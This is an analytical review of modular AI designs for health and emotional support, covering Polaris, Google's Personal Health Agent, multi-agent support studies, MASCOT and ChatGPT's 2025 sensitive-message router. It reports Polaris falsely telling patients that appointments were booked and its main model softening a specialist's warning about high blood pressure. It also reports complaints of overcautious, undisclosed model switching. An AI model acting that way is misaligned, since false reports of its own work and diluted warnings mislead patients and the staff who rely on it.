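The designs in the last section add empathy to a model that already handles the facts. Polaris, Hippocratic AI's telephone assistant for patients, instead has one model hold the whole conversation and supply the empathy, while separately trained specialists check the medicines, test results and symptoms that the patient mentions. Google's Personal Health Agent, a research system, also separates expertise from coaching, but all its parts run on existing Gemini models. Both systems beat the general models their developers compared them with. It is harder to tell how much of that advantage comes from specialisation, because both systems also used more computation, more data and extra checks.

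### How Polaris divides the work

*Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes a Hippocratic AI system that phones patients to do routine nursing tasks, such as reviewing their medicines or preparing them for a colonoscopy, but does not diagnose. The main model has 70 to 100 billion weights, and the specialists run on models of 50 to 100 billion each, for a total of more than a trillion.

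The company argues for dividing the system on the grounds that the main model needs a long stretch of conversation in its prompt to sound natural, but most of that text is irrelevant to working out a dose, so a specialist can work with a narrower instruction. The medication specialist has one model that picks out any medicine the patient mentions, even if mispronounced, and another that compares the patient's dose with the prescription or with physician-approved tables. The laboratory specialist extracts test results and compares them with the normal range for the patient's age and sex. The escalation specialist has one model to detect worrying symptoms, another to track whether the patient has answered the necessary follow-up questions, and a third to decide whether a human nurse should take over. Other specialists verify the patient's identity, keep track of the call's checklist, suggest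 restaurant meals and look up hospital policies.

In Polaris, the medication, laboratory and symptom models process every turn alongside the main model, rather than a router sending each message to a single model. If a patient mentions a tight chest while chatting about gardening, the symptom model still receives the message. A message that needs two skills also reaches both models. The specialist models can still make mistakes, and a false alarm adds an irrelevant instruction to the main model's prompt.

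### How Hippocratic AI trained the parts

The company first trained a foundation model on care plans, drug databases and medical manuals. It then had nurses hold simulated calls with actors playing patients, and the nurses marked where a specialist model should act and what it should do. The company trained the main model and the specialists on these calls, put them in the nurse's role, had nurses correct their replies, and repeated the process.

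The special

ists learned from human labels. To train the medication models, for example, nurses played patients who took the wrong dose or misunderstood their prescription. The main model had a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which nurses ranked several replies to the same message. The company told them to judge replies first on medical safety and accuracy, then on empathy and bedside manner.

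Polaris therefore separates the weights but doesn't reward the conversational model for comfort alone, which reduces the risk that it learns to please patients at the expense of the truth. This main model was also trained on medicine, so it isn't purely a comforting module.

The main model was also trained to work with the specialist models. Its training prompts included their messages, and when nurses rewrote a poor reply, the new version had to follow those messages.

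### One call through the system

Suppose Polaris phones a patient with heart failure. The main model starts without the patient's medical records, so it can't reveal them to the wrong person. It asks for a name and date of birth, and a second component checks the answers against a protected database. The system loads the records and the first checklist items into the main model's prompt only after this check.

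Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a patient who, when the main model asks about over-the-counter medicines, says they take 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day. The detector identifies the drug, and the specialist compares the daily total of 4,800 mg with a limit of 3,200 mg. An ordinary program then adds a short note to the main model's prompt, stating that more than 3,200 mg could be harmful and that the escalation specialist should be called. In its spoken reply, the main model says it is sorry to hear about the high dose, warns that it could be harmful, and asks the patient to hold for a nurse. The patient hears one voice throughout and never sees the specialist's message.

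The main model can also weaken a specialist's finding when it writes the reply. In another published example, a patient reports a blood pressure of 140 over 90 and blames the miso soup they had the night before. The laboratory specialist's message gives the normal ranges and states that both numbers are high. The escalation specialist's message instructs the main model to tell the patient that it has noted the high blood pressure for the care team. The main model replies that salty food such as miso soup can raise blood pressure temporarily, adds that it has made a note, and moves on to the next topic. It doesn't give the normal range or say plainly that the reading is high.

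The reply leans towards the patient's own explanation, which neither specialist had endorsed, although Mukherjee and colleagues present the reply as a safe way to combine two instructions. In the 2024 algorithm, the specialists send their messages before the main model writes. No component checks the finished reply before the patient hears it, so it can be inaccurate even when the specialists are accurate.

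### Ratings from nurses and physicians

Hippocratic AI evaluated its own product by recruiting more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians to play patients in over 3,475 calls. The participants knew they were talking to an AI. Sixty of the nurses also had calls with human nurses who followed the same scenarios.

Nurses gave Polaris an average of 86.3% for bedside manner and the human nurses 82.7%. Polaris's lead came entirely from one of the four questions, whether the caller "got to know you as a person", on which Polaris scored 78.4% and the human nurses 57.6%. On the other three, about listening, caring and feeling able to confide, the human nurses averaged 91.0% and Polaris 88.9%.

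The raters found nothing incorrect in the advice on 96.9% of Polaris calls and 81.2% of human calls. They judged that 0.04% of Polaris calls contained advice that could cause severe harm. They found no such advice in the human calls, but there were far too few of those calls to reveal an error that rare. Nobody rated a general model in this part of the study, so the results can't show whether dividing the system helped.

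### Testing the specialists

On narrower tasks, the company did compare Polaris with two general models, GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and Llama 2 70B, which was closer in size to Polaris's main model. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each system handled correctly, according to the clinicians and healthcare researchers who reviewed the replies for Mukherjee and colleagues.

| Task | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 | Polaris |
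|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a lab result with its normal range | 48 | 78 | 96 |
| Check a dose against the prescription | 72 | 97 | 94 |
| Recognise a medicine that is unsuitable for the patient's condition | 31 | 56 | 89 |
| Recognise a toxic dose of an over-the-counter medicine | 9 | 38 | 82 |
| Recommend a suitable restaurant meal | 2 | 28 | 74 |
| Answer questions about hospital policy | 18 | 36 | 86 |

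GPT-4 was slightly better at checking a dose against the prescription. Polaris's largest leads were on tasks where its specialists could consult a reference source, such as the physicians' tables of unsuitable medicines or a nutrition database that the company's nutritionists had extended by hand. GPT-4 had the hospital policies in its prompt, but the paper mentions no similar help with medicines or nutrition. Some of Polaris's advantage may therefore come from better information, and a general model with the same sources might have closed much of the gap.

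One of GPT-4's mistakes suggests that a separate step can help even when the model already has the relevant knowledge. A woman asked whether a haemoglobin level of 16 was normal. GPT-4 said yes, then correctly gave the normal range for women as 12 to 15.5. A component that only compares numbers with ranges should make this mistake less often, and it could be a few lines of ordinary code.

### Production figures from 2026

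*Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes Polaris 4, which the company says has made more than 10 million patient calls. The system now has over thirty specialist models, and its main model has grown to 300 billion weights. The researchers made the main model by removing layers from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and training what remained.

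The document compares GPT-4o, the main model alone and the full system. This comparison is the company's closest test of whether the specialist models help. The figures are error rates in per cent.

| Task | GPT-4o | Main model alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab results and vital signs | 18.0 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Medicines | 10.9 | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| Escalation to a human | 15.0 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
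| Booking appointments | 23.1 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| Filling in forms | 64.6 | 15.0 | 0.5 |

On lab results, the full system beats GPT-4o by 18 points, and the main model alone beats it by 16.5. This suggests one model trained for health conversations can handle most of that work. The specialists matter more for escalation and booking, where the main model alone makes many errors.

These comparisons are weaker than they look in the table. Mukherjee and colleagues drew the figures from several kinds of evaluation, including audits of live calls and simulations, so the columns may not describe the same calls. GPT-4o is also an old baseline for 2026. The 0.01% error rate on live calls could be low partly because few of them contain a difficult question about medicines.

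The safety figures have a similar problem. The 2026 document reports correct advice in 99.9% of connected calls, compared with 81.16% for human clinicians, and no harmful errors. The human figures for correct advice and for every harm category are identical to those in the 2024 survey. The company therefore seems to be comparing live patient calls in 2025 and 2026 with role-played calls from two years earlier.

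The 2024 paper reported no potentially fatal advice from the first version of Polaris in 3,475 test calls, but the 2026 document gives a rate of 0.06% for that version. The difference may come from a larger test, since the company has now had clinicians assess more than 300,000 interactions across several versions. At a rate of 0.06%, a test of 3,475 calls would contain about two such errors on average, but about one in eight tests of that size would contain none, so a few thousand calls are too few to rule out the most serious failures.

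Small error rates can also add up within a call. In two audits of randomly sampled calls, reviewers corrected 0.12% and 0.17% of form fields, but 0.58% and 0.44% of calls had at least one wrong field.

Polaris 4 also hands fewer patients to humans. Between June and August 2025, the share of calls that needed an immediate transfer or a human review within a day fell from 3.4% to 0.77%. The company reports that errors in escalation also fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%. The lower rates are an improvement only if the reviewers reliably find the emergencies that the system missed. Automated raters score every call, but they may fail to recognize the same emergencies as the escalation specialist.

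The company tested empathy separately from medical accuracy. On HEART, a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, Polaris won 78.7% of its empathy comparisons, and GPT-4o won 41.1% of its own. The test covered only the main model, without messages from the specialists. Patients rated live calls 8.95 out of 10 on average, which suggests that the full system is pleasant to talk to. But the company hasn't published a test that measures empathy and accuracy in the same replies, with and without the specialists, which a developer would need to judge the trade-off.

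### Google's Personal Health Agent

Google's system answers questions about a person's health using data from a fitness tracker, blood tests and medical history. Heydari, Gu and colleagues started from 1,370 real health queries and a survey of 555 users, and concluded that the assistant needed three skills (*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, 2025).

The data analyst writes a plan for a statistical analysis, then writes and runs code to carry it out. The domain expert interprets symptoms and test results using web search and medical databases. The health coach asks about the user's goals and obstacles before suggesting a plan. It draws on motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

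An orchestrator, also built on Gemini, reads each query and picks one agent to lead the reply and others to support it. If a user asks how to sleep better based on last week's data, the analyst first works out how the user slept, and the coach then leads the reply. The lead agent checks the combined material for gaps and errors before replying. The orchestrator then records the user's goals, preferences and obstacles for later turns.

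Heydari and colleagues state that they did not set out to train a new model. All the parts run on Gemini 2.0 models and differ only in their role prompts, tools and order of work, so none is separately trained in the sense used here. This means the coach can't have lost medical knowledge through training for warmth, and the expert hasn't gained any from separate medical training.

On 2,145 exam questions about endocrinology, cardiology, sleep and fitness, the expert scored 83.6%, compared with 81.8% for the same Gemini model without the tools and working method. In a separate test, 17 users judged answers to 50 personal health questions and rated 96.9% of the expert's answers as trustworthy, compared with 38.7% of plain Gemini's. This gap is much larger than the one in exam scores, and the expert's use of citations probably explains much of it.

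The coach shows what a developer can gain by dividing only the instructions. In pilot tests, a single long prompt produced a coach that either gave advice too early or kept asking questions. The researchers added one module to decide when to recommend something and another to decide when to end the conversation. In a study with 31 people, conversations with the new coach came to a natural end 83.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for Gemini with a simple prompt, a difference of three conversations. Three coaching experts who read the transcripts preferred the new coach more clearly than the users had. The researchers also found that a warm, encouraging style irritated users when the coach hadn't understood their situation.

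### Comparing the team with one agent

To test the whole system, the researchers created 50 personas based on real participants' data. A Gemini model played each persona in a conversation with each of three systems, producing 150 transcripts. Twenty ordinary users and five experts in health coaching and fitness read all the transcripts without knowing which system each came from.

The single agent could write code and search the web. In the parallel design, all three specialists answered every query independently, and an orchestrator merged their answers. The table shows the results from Heydari and colleagues.

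| Measure | Single agent | Parallel specialists | Personal Health Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' first choice overall | 26.5% | 24.8% | 48.7% |
| Experts' first choice for quality | 4.4% | 15.6% | 80.0% |
| Experts' rating of overall quality | 65.2% | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Model calls per turn | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Average response time | 36 seconds | 244 seconds | 205 seconds |

The parallel design used more than twice as many model calls as the single agent, but users liked it no better, and some found its merged answers disjointed. Experts preferred it to the single agent, probably because they noticed the extra technical depth. The Personal Health Agent beat the parallel design with slightly fewer calls, so the amount of computation can't explain that result. Choosing a lead agent and reviewing the combined material seem to matter more than having three specialists answer at once.

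The comparison with the single agent is less informative because the researchers took that agent from earlier work and did not give it the coach's instructions, the final review or the same number of calls. As the first section explained, one model playing all the roles in turn can often match a team of its own copies. A single Gemini following the same steps might therefore have done as well as the team.

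The raters in the Google study read finished transcripts, so they did not have to wait nearly three and a half minutes for a reply. That delay would be unacceptable for someone with a tight chest. Polaris runs its specialists in parallel, and its main model starts replying in about 0.4 seconds. The Google study measured quality through ratings and preferences and did not report a rate of dangerous advice for the three systems, but it found that the domain expert left its reasoning incomplete in 8.5% of interactions.

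### When several agents help, and when they add errors

Several of the same researchers worked on a larger experiment that controls for computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design. Every design had the same tools, task prompts and overall limit on steps. In the "independent" team, the agents worked alone and the system simply joined their answers together. In the "centralised" team, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the other two teams, the agents discussed the task among themselves, one team with a coordinator and the other without.

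The results depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, where different agents could usefully investigate different sources at the same time, the single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and the centralised team 63.1%. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the centralised team 28.2% and the independent team 17.0%. Making an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which took a single lookup, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

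Teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, but there were exceptions. On office tasks, the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, while a team that discussed its work without a coordinator succeeded 66.4% of the time.

The experiment's best-known numbers concern errors, and they are easy to misread. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. They do not mean that a team gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. For final results, the researchers divide the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

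A = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

Here P is the share of tasks completed successfully. A was typically between 1.1 and 1.3, so teams failed somewhat more often overall. The centralised team eliminated more than four in ten failures on financial analysis (A = 0.369 / 0.651 ≈ 0.57). Failures nearly doubled for the independent team on planning (A = 0.830 / 0.432 ≈ 1.92).

These experiments varied how agents communicate, and did not test separately trained specialists or involve distressed users. They do suggest that splitting up a task helps when its parts can be done independently. A reply to a frightened patient often can't be split that way, because the comforting part depends on the medical part: it is wrong to reassure someone before knowing whether they are in danger. Polaris handles this by having one model write the whole reply after the specialists have reported.

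*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, a mainly theoretical paper from 2026, gives a mathematical account of the same pattern. It derives conditions under which a team of agents with a fixed budget improves on its members or collapses. It concludes that adding agents is not enough, and that designers have to change properties of the team, such as how strongly the agents' failures are correlated.

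### Specialisation, computation or a second check?

The clearest evidence for a second check comes from Polaris's appointment booking. The system sometimes told patients that it had booked an appointment when it hadn't. Mukherjee and colleagues found this in 0.49% of audited interactions, and in 0.13% after they switched on a verifier that compares the main model's claims with the booking system. In the notation of the first section, the verifier caught and repaired a share c of the errors:

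c = (0.49 − 0.13) / 0.49 ≈ 0.73

Further checks after the call found the remaining cases within minutes, so that staff could phone the patient back.

This verifier works well because it has access to the real schedule. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same cases, as the handoff experiments in the first section showed, but a database doesn't share a language model's mistakes. The medication specialist has a similar advantage when it consults the patient's prescription. There is no such record for checking whether a frightened patient feels understood.

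Neither company isolated the effect of training a specialist separately. When Hippocratic AI adds its specialists to the main model, it adds new weights, reference tables, computation and checks at once. Google kept the weights the same and still got much higher expert ratings, which shows that dividing the work better can help without any specialist training.

Hippocratic AI could measure the effect of separate training by replacing one specialist with a copy of its main model. The copy would get a role prompt, the same tables and the same place in the system, and both versions of the system would process the same calls. Any increase in errors would measure the effect of the specialist's own training. If errors stayed the same, the gain would have come from the extra step and the better information.

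## One agent to comfort and one to advise: experiments with visible pairs

Polaris presents its specialists as a single speaker, but an assistant can also present its modules as separate speakers in a group chat. A user who writes about a tight chest might then get comfort from one agent and advice from another. In *From Dyads to Groups*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried this with people discussing real distress. Participants felt more helped by two agents than by one, but the evidence for giving the two agents different jobs is much weaker.

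### Two agents compared with one

For the first experiment, Hu and colleagues recruited 150 people online and analysed the answers of 140. Each participant described a conflict with a friend or relative that had made them angry, and a worry about work, money or health that frightened them. They discussed each problem for at least five exchanges, either with a single agent or with a pair called Agent 1 and Agent 2. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 7 how much the conversation had made them feel better, changed their perspective and reduced their negative feelings.

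The pair averaged 5.39 and the single agent 4.83 (p = 0.006, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about six times in a thousand). The difference is about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings. The p-value is probably too low, because the test treated 262 ratings from 140 people as independent when most of them gave two. If each person's two ratings correlated at 0.5, the correct p-value would be nearer 0.02.

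Participants also felt more connected to the agents in the pair, by 0.59 points, and those who felt more connected rated the support as more helpful. In the researchers' statistical model, connection explains about 60% of the pair's advantage. However, participants rated connection and helpfulness at the same time, so feeling helped may have made them feel connected. The pair did not seem significantly more trustworthy.

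Some of the pair's advantage may come from the amount of text. The prompt limited the single agent to 300 characters per turn and the pair to 600 between them, so people in the group chat could receive twice as much supportive text.

The second experiment compared groups of two, three and four agents, which scored 4.91, 5.33 and 4.92. These differences were not significant (p = 0.15), and the experiment didn't include a single agent. The pair used the same prompt as in the first experiment but scored almost half a point lower. In the third experiment it scored 4.82, practically the same as the single agent in the first. The participants were different each time, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the main result needs to be replicated, because the pair's score varied as much between experiments as it had differed from the single agent's in the first.

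### Dividing comfort and advice

In the third experiment, Hu and colleagues assigned each of 245 people to one of five kinds of pair and analysed the answers of 215. The researchers prompted comforting agents to offer empathy, encouragement and validation, and advising agents to offer advice, referrals and teaching. The table gives the average helpfulness ratings.

| Pair | Helpfulness (1 to 7) | Standard deviation |
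|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 comforts, Agent 2 advises | 5.01 | 1.52 |
| Agent 1 advises, Agent 2 comforts | 4.90 | 1.62 |
| No assigned roles | 4.82 | 1.76 |
| Both comfort | 4.59 | 1.87 |
| Both advise | 4.30 | 1.95 |

The overall test for any difference among the five gave p = 0.087. Hu and colleagues write that the results support their prediction that the mix of roles would significantly affect helpfulness, but the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

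The most important comparison for a modular assistant is between the divided pairs and the pair without roles. The divided pairs were rated only 0.19 and 0.08 points higher. With about 80 ratings for each kind of pair, even the larger gap is smaller than its standard error, so the experiment provides almost no evidence that dividing comfort from advice helps.

The low scores of the matched pairs are more informative. On average, they were about half a point below the divided pairs, and participants felt significantly less connected to them than to the pair without roles. But under their prompts, two comforters could not give any advice and two advisers could not offer any comfort, whereas each agent in a divided pair was only told to focus on its own job. The most likely lesson is that people feel less helped when either comfort or advice is missing, however many agents there are.

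Participants noticed the roles. When Agent 1 was the comforter, it scored 6.08 for emotional support and 4.70 for information, while its partner, the adviser, scored 4.45 and 5.96. Agents without roles scored between 5.5 and 5.8 on both. Forbidding an agent to use the other skill did not seem to make it better at its own. The two comforters scored about 5.4 for emotional support and the two advisers about 5.1 for information, both below the agents without roles.

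### Two names for one model

In all three experiments, a single call to GPT-4o produced both agents' messages. The prompt described a group chat and asked the model to write a message for each agent, or "No Reply" if one had nothing to add. The interface then displayed the messages under two names. By contrast, the agents in Google's health system had their own prompts. Because neither agent in these experiments was trained or rewarded separately, the results can't test the argument for separate incentives.

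Hu and colleagues generated the agents' messages together so that the agents could build on each other's words without repeating them. In an earlier pilot with 74 analysed participants, they had used separate calls for four agents with invented ages and occupations, which answered in separate threads, as on a forum. The four agents scored 4.99 and the single agent 5.44 (p = 0.061). Hu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the forum layout, which made users follow several conversations at once. The pilot also differed from the later experiment in the number of agents, their personas and the way it generated their messages, any of which could have contributed.

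None of these experiments tested whether the advice was correct. Someone frightened about a symptom could feel better after bad advice and give the conversation the top rating, so these ratings can't show whether a pair is reliable.

A smaller study gave visible agents different information as well as different roles. Yang, Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Supporting Construction Worker Well-Being with a Multi-Agent Conversational AI System*, built a group with a safety specialist, a human resources adviser and a fellow worker who offered emotional support. Eleven of the twelve participants preferred the group to a single GPT-4o assistant, and the group scored 85 out of 100 for usability, compared with 72 for the single assistant. But the single assistant had no persona and none of the group's reference documents, and either difference could explain the preference.

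### The influence of extra voices

The same arguments can be more persuasive when several agents present them. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had just over 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The scripted arguments were the same whether one agent made them all or several took turns. When the agents disagreed with the participant, opinions on a six-point scale moved 0.51 points towards the agents' side with three agents and 0.16 points away from it with one. Five agents were not significantly more persuasive than one.

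This design would also suit emotional support. Hu and colleagues could have shown some participants both agents' messages under one name. This would have separated the effect of a second speaker from the effect of a longer reply.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether extra advisers improve decisions. In the main experiment, 260 participants predicted people's incomes, criminal reoffending and interest in a second date, with help from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a decision tree (a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions) that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. Decisions were more accurate with three advisers than with one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating, but not significantly more accurate on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

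Agreement among the advisers also made people abandon correct answers. In the income task, when participants were right at first and the majority of a three-adviser panel was wrong, they kept their answer 60% of the time if one adviser dissented. If all three agreed, they kept it only 21% of the time.

Unlike the decision trees, two agents written by one call to GPT-4o are likely to make the same mistakes. If both told a user that a tight chest was probably due to stress, their agreement would add hardly any evidence, but the user might find it more convincing than one agent's opinion.

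### How MASCOT trains its agents

In groups of agents, those with different roles tend to drift back to the same generic manner, and they often agree with one another without adding anything. To correct this, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MASCOT*, used training as well as prompts to keep the roles distinct. In emotional conversations, an agent called the Anchor validates painful feelings, the Catalyst explores why something happened and what to do next, and the Beacon celebrates good news. All three run on Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained with adapters.

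The first stage trains the agents that speak. The model writes eight replies to the same message in the same role, and GPT-4o rates each for emotional expression, empathy, fit with the role, relevance and contribution to the conversation. Wang and colleagues keep pairs of replies whose average ratings differ by at least half a point, then train a small model to produce a score r that is higher for the better reply. The training minimises

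−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

where σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The further the better reply's score is above the worse one's, the smaller this quantity becomes.

The reward for a speaker is then

R = r(message, role, reply) + format score.

Reinforcement learning generates a group of replies to each message and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To earn the format score, the model must reason at length before answering but keep its final reply under 64 tokens, about 50 words. This limit keeps the chat lively but leaves little room for a medical warning and its explanation.

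The role is part of the reward's input, so a gentle reply can score well for the Anchor and badly for the Catalyst. In this sense, each agent has its own incentive. But the formulas use one set of speaker weights and one scoring model for all roles, so training one role can still interfere with another.

The second stage trains a director, which has an adapter of its own. At each turn it chooses the next speaker and writes an instruction, for example to build up the user's pride in a small success. The speakers' weights stay fixed, and another copy of the model plays the user. Training starts from a random point in a conversation, tries several instructions there, and continues each version to the end. The director's reward is

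R_group = score for the instruction and the whole conversation + diversity score.

The diversity score is +1 if different agents contributed and −1 otherwise. The other score comes from a model trained on GPT-4o's ratings of engagement, originality, faithfulness to the roles and coherence. The director is thus a router that learns from whole conversations. Neither its reward nor the speakers' reward depends on whether the advice is correct.

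### What MASCOT improved

Wang and colleagues compared MASCOT with other groups of agents that had the same roles. Some used only prompts, one had learned to imitate conversations written by GPT-4o, and another, MultiAgentESC, debated and voted on its replies. The study did not compare MASCOT with a single assistant, so it shows that training can improve a group but not that a group is better than one agent.

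In conversations about negative emotions, MASCOT scored 70.5 out of 100 for individual replies, and the next best, MultiAgentESC, scored 63.0. In conversations about positive emotions, they scored 76.9 and 67.6. The largest improvement was in keeping to a role, which rose by 14.1 points in positive conversations. The agents trained by imitation scored only 44.1 in negative conversations, while agents given the same roles through a plain prompt scored 55.1. The imitation-trained agents also contradicted one another most often.

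Wang and colleagues also removed each stage of training in turn. Without the speakers' training, the empathy score fell from 72.8 to 65.1. Without the director's training, and with agents speaking in random order, the score for useful contributions fell only from 71.3 to 70.1. Most of the improvement in the replies therefore seems to come from rewarding them individually.

GPT-4o was the main judge and had also supplied the ratings behind the rewards, so its scores could partly reflect the same biases that shaped those rewards. But two other models also ranked MASCOT first, and human raters preferred it to MultiAgentESC in 68.5% of judgments and to a prompted group in 69%. In a further study, 20 people rated whether the conversations avoided harmful advice or language, and MASCOT scored slightly but not significantly higher than the prompted group.

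In one test conversation, a woman remembered being lonely abroad with a new baby while her husband was travelling. MultiAgentESC's agents kept telling her that her feelings were valid. In MASCOT's version, one agent acknowledged the loneliness, another asked what strengths had helped her through it, and a third praised her patience. The replies complemented one another, but none depended on a factual claim that could be wrong.

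Agents with different roles may also give a frightened user conflicting responses. Wang and colleagues warn that agents can increase distress if they alternate between validating feelings, urging action and challenging the user's thinking, and that conflicting advice may seem more authoritative when it comes from a group. They suggest training the director to detect these conflicts and either reconcile the views or choose one. For the chest-pain message, the director would have to put the advice to call an ambulance ahead of the Anchor's focus on the user's feelings.

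### Comfort and advice in one reply

When humans give emotional support, the same person comforts and advises. *ESConv* contains conversations between distressed people and trained crowdworkers, labelled with strategies such as asking questions, reassuring and suggesting. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021), which introduced the collection, reports that the supporters usually asked questions early and made suggestions later, and used comforting strategies at a fairly constant rate throughout. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 18% of their replies combined at least two strategies.

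Bai and colleagues gave language models a prompt that allowed several strategies in one reply. Six raters with a background in psychology compared the models' replies with the original human replies to 25 conversations. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.70 out of 7 for comforting and 5.30 for suggestions, while the human supporters scored 4.38 and 4.00. One model can evidently do both jobs in the same message. However, the raters admitted that they favoured long, comprehensive replies, and this kind of preference may also have helped the pair of agents in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

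In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining support strategies in one reply helps. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on *ESConv*. The first could use only one strategy per reply. The "All-in-One" version wrote all its strategies in a single pass, and the "One-by-One" version added them one at a time, deciding after each whether to continue. GPT-5 played the distressed person in 130 conversations and judged whether the problem had been resolved within ten turns.

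The single-strategy model succeeded in 18 conversations (13.85%), All-in-One in 23 (17.69%) and One-by-One in 21 (16.15%). Combining strategies can't explain these small gains, because both new models still averaged almost exactly one strategy per turn. Most of their training examples contained only one strategy.

Zhu and colleagues next trained the models to reason about the person's situation before replying, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for choosing the same sequence of strategies as the human supporter. If the human reassured and then made a suggestion, a model that only reassured would earn half the score for strategies. Success rose to 34.62% for All-in-One and 40% for One-by-One, which averaged 1.2 strategies per turn after this training. The single-strategy model received neither kind of training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from combining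 strategies.

The success rate is also a doubtful measure of support. DeepSeek-R1, whose replies Bai's raters had preferred to human ones, succeeded in none of the 130 conversations. In one of its failures, the simulated user had persuaded two feuding friends to talk to each other and felt relieved, but GPT-5 did not count the problem as solved.

Three human annotators ranked 50 conversations from each of three models, with 1 as the best rank. All-in-One averaged 1.84 for comforting and 1.62 for suggestions, One-by-One 1.92 and 1.98, and the single-strategy model 2.24 and 2.40. All-in-One and One-by-One had the same kinds of extra training, so comparing them is reasonably fair. All-in-One, which writes comfort and advice in one pass, produced the better-ranked suggestions, although One-by-One did better in the simulation. Neither evaluation checked whether the suggestions were correct.

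These results give developers little reason to split comfort and advice between two speakers, at least when the same model writes both. A separate adviser could still be useful in practice because the interface can show its message unedited. But the system would have to check that the comforting agent's message doesn't weaken the adviser's warning, just as it would when adding comforting sentences around a fixed draft.

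## Sending distressed users to a different model: routing in ChatGPT

The people in those experiments could see that two agents were replying to them. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT messages to a different model in the middle of a conversation, and users learned of a switch only if they noticed it or asked. A few weeks later, the company retrained ChatGPT's default model to handle the same kinds of conversations better. It has published scores for the models involved, which allow a rough comparison of routing with retraining.

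### How the switch worked

ChatGPT already had a router before OpenAI used it to send distressed users to a different model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the default a system that chose between GPT-5 Instant, a fast chat model, and GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. The router became the focus of complaints, as the headline of Fortune's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash* (2025) indicates, and many users demanded the return of an older model, GPT-4o.

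On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a second use for the router. It would soon send conversations with detected signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI thought this was safer because it trains its reasoning models to think through its safety guidelines before replying. In its tests, these models followed the guidelines more consistently than other models and were harder to manipulate.

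After users noticed the switches later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The router judged each message separately, and switches away from the default model were temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which, as The Decoder pointed out, covers much more than acute distress. The replacement could be a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Users had found a variant labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", but OpenAI didn't explain in its announcements how it trained this variant, so it is unclear how specialised the model was.

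On 3 October, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company had retrained GPT-5 Instant with advice from mental health experts, and the model now handled these messages "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking and more quickly. The router would therefore send them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected the automatic setting or any model without reasoning. Users already talking to GPT-5 Instant stayed on it, so the router mainly switched people who had deliberately chosen an older model such as GPT-4o.

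### Complaints about switching

Many of those people were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater". In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying subscriber objected that they couldn't lock a conversation to GPT-4o. They found the substitute more limited, and the changes disrupted their ongoing projects.

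Others thought the system was too cautious. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, although many experts and users welcomed the safeguards. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user called lex-au, reports that a friendly phrase and the name of a persona were enough to trigger a switch. This was one person's informal test, so it can't show how common needless switches were.

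Needless switches were probably common because real emergencies are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would catch 450 of the 500 real cases and flag about 5,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten switches would be needless. A stricter detector would annoy fewer people but miss more emergencies. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off in its measurements of sensitive conversations, but its posts don't give the router's rates of missed and needless switches.

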